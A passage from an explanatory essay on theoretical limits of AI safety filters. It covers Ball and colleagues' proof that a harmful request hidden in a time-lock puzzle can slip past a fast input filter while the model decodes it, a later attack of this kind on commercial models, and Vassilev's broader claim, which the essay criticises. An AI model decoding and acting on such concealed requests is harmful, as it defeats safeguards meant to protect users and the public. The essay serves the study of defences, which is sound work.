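where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. For a toy version, take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who does not know the primes starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and ends with 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11. That person can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and get 2^4 = 16 at once. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, and cryptographers believe that using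 many computers in parallel would not speed up the solution much.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. The model has time to recover the request, but a much faster filter does not. The filter also can't detect the puzzle, because no program with so little time can distinguish the text from a harmless prompt.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist too. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's parameters. Harmless prompts must be varied, and the filter must let them through with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

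Even then, the theorem shows only that such a filter fails for some models, and the proof constructs one with a special ability to find and solve hidden puzzles. The first version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that this model's behavior may be contrived. It also covers cases in which the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker uses a public key belonging to the model. In those cases even a much slower filter fails, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker. The theorem is a problem for a regulator who wants one fast filter that works on every model, but it does not rule out a good filter for a particular model.

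Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies only when harm is hard to recognise from the answer, for example because it appears only after someone carries out a complicated plan. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

Neither theorem covers refusal training, because it changes the model itself. Anthropic's newer classifiers are also partly outside the theorems' scope, since they read Claude's internal activations. The researchers conclude that judgement about harm has to be built into the model, which supports some kind of refusal training. But they also report that a later attack based on their idea worked on several commercial models with built-in safeguards, so building the judgement in does not guarantee that it will work.

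In cryptography, a hard mathematical problem usually protects the defender, who holds the secret key, but in this proof it protects the attacker, who knows the secret primes.

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, makes a much broader claim, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, whatever the system's architecture. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. However, the unprovable statements in Vassilev's proof are about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about that length. The claim also cannot be right unless the system is required to remain useful, because a single rule that blocks every prompt would stop all attacks. Vassilev's theorem lacks this requirement,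 which Ball and colleagues include.

The practical advice based on this proof is more convincing than the proof. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for building an attack, and that updating the rules can make their task harder because old prompts may stop working. When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it recommended constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

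A cipher's security also depends on how much work an attack takes, but a cipher designer can calculate from the key's length how much work it takes to try every key. A model developer has to estimate the work needed for a jailbreak by paying people to look for one, and the estimate can fall as soon as someone thinks of a better method.
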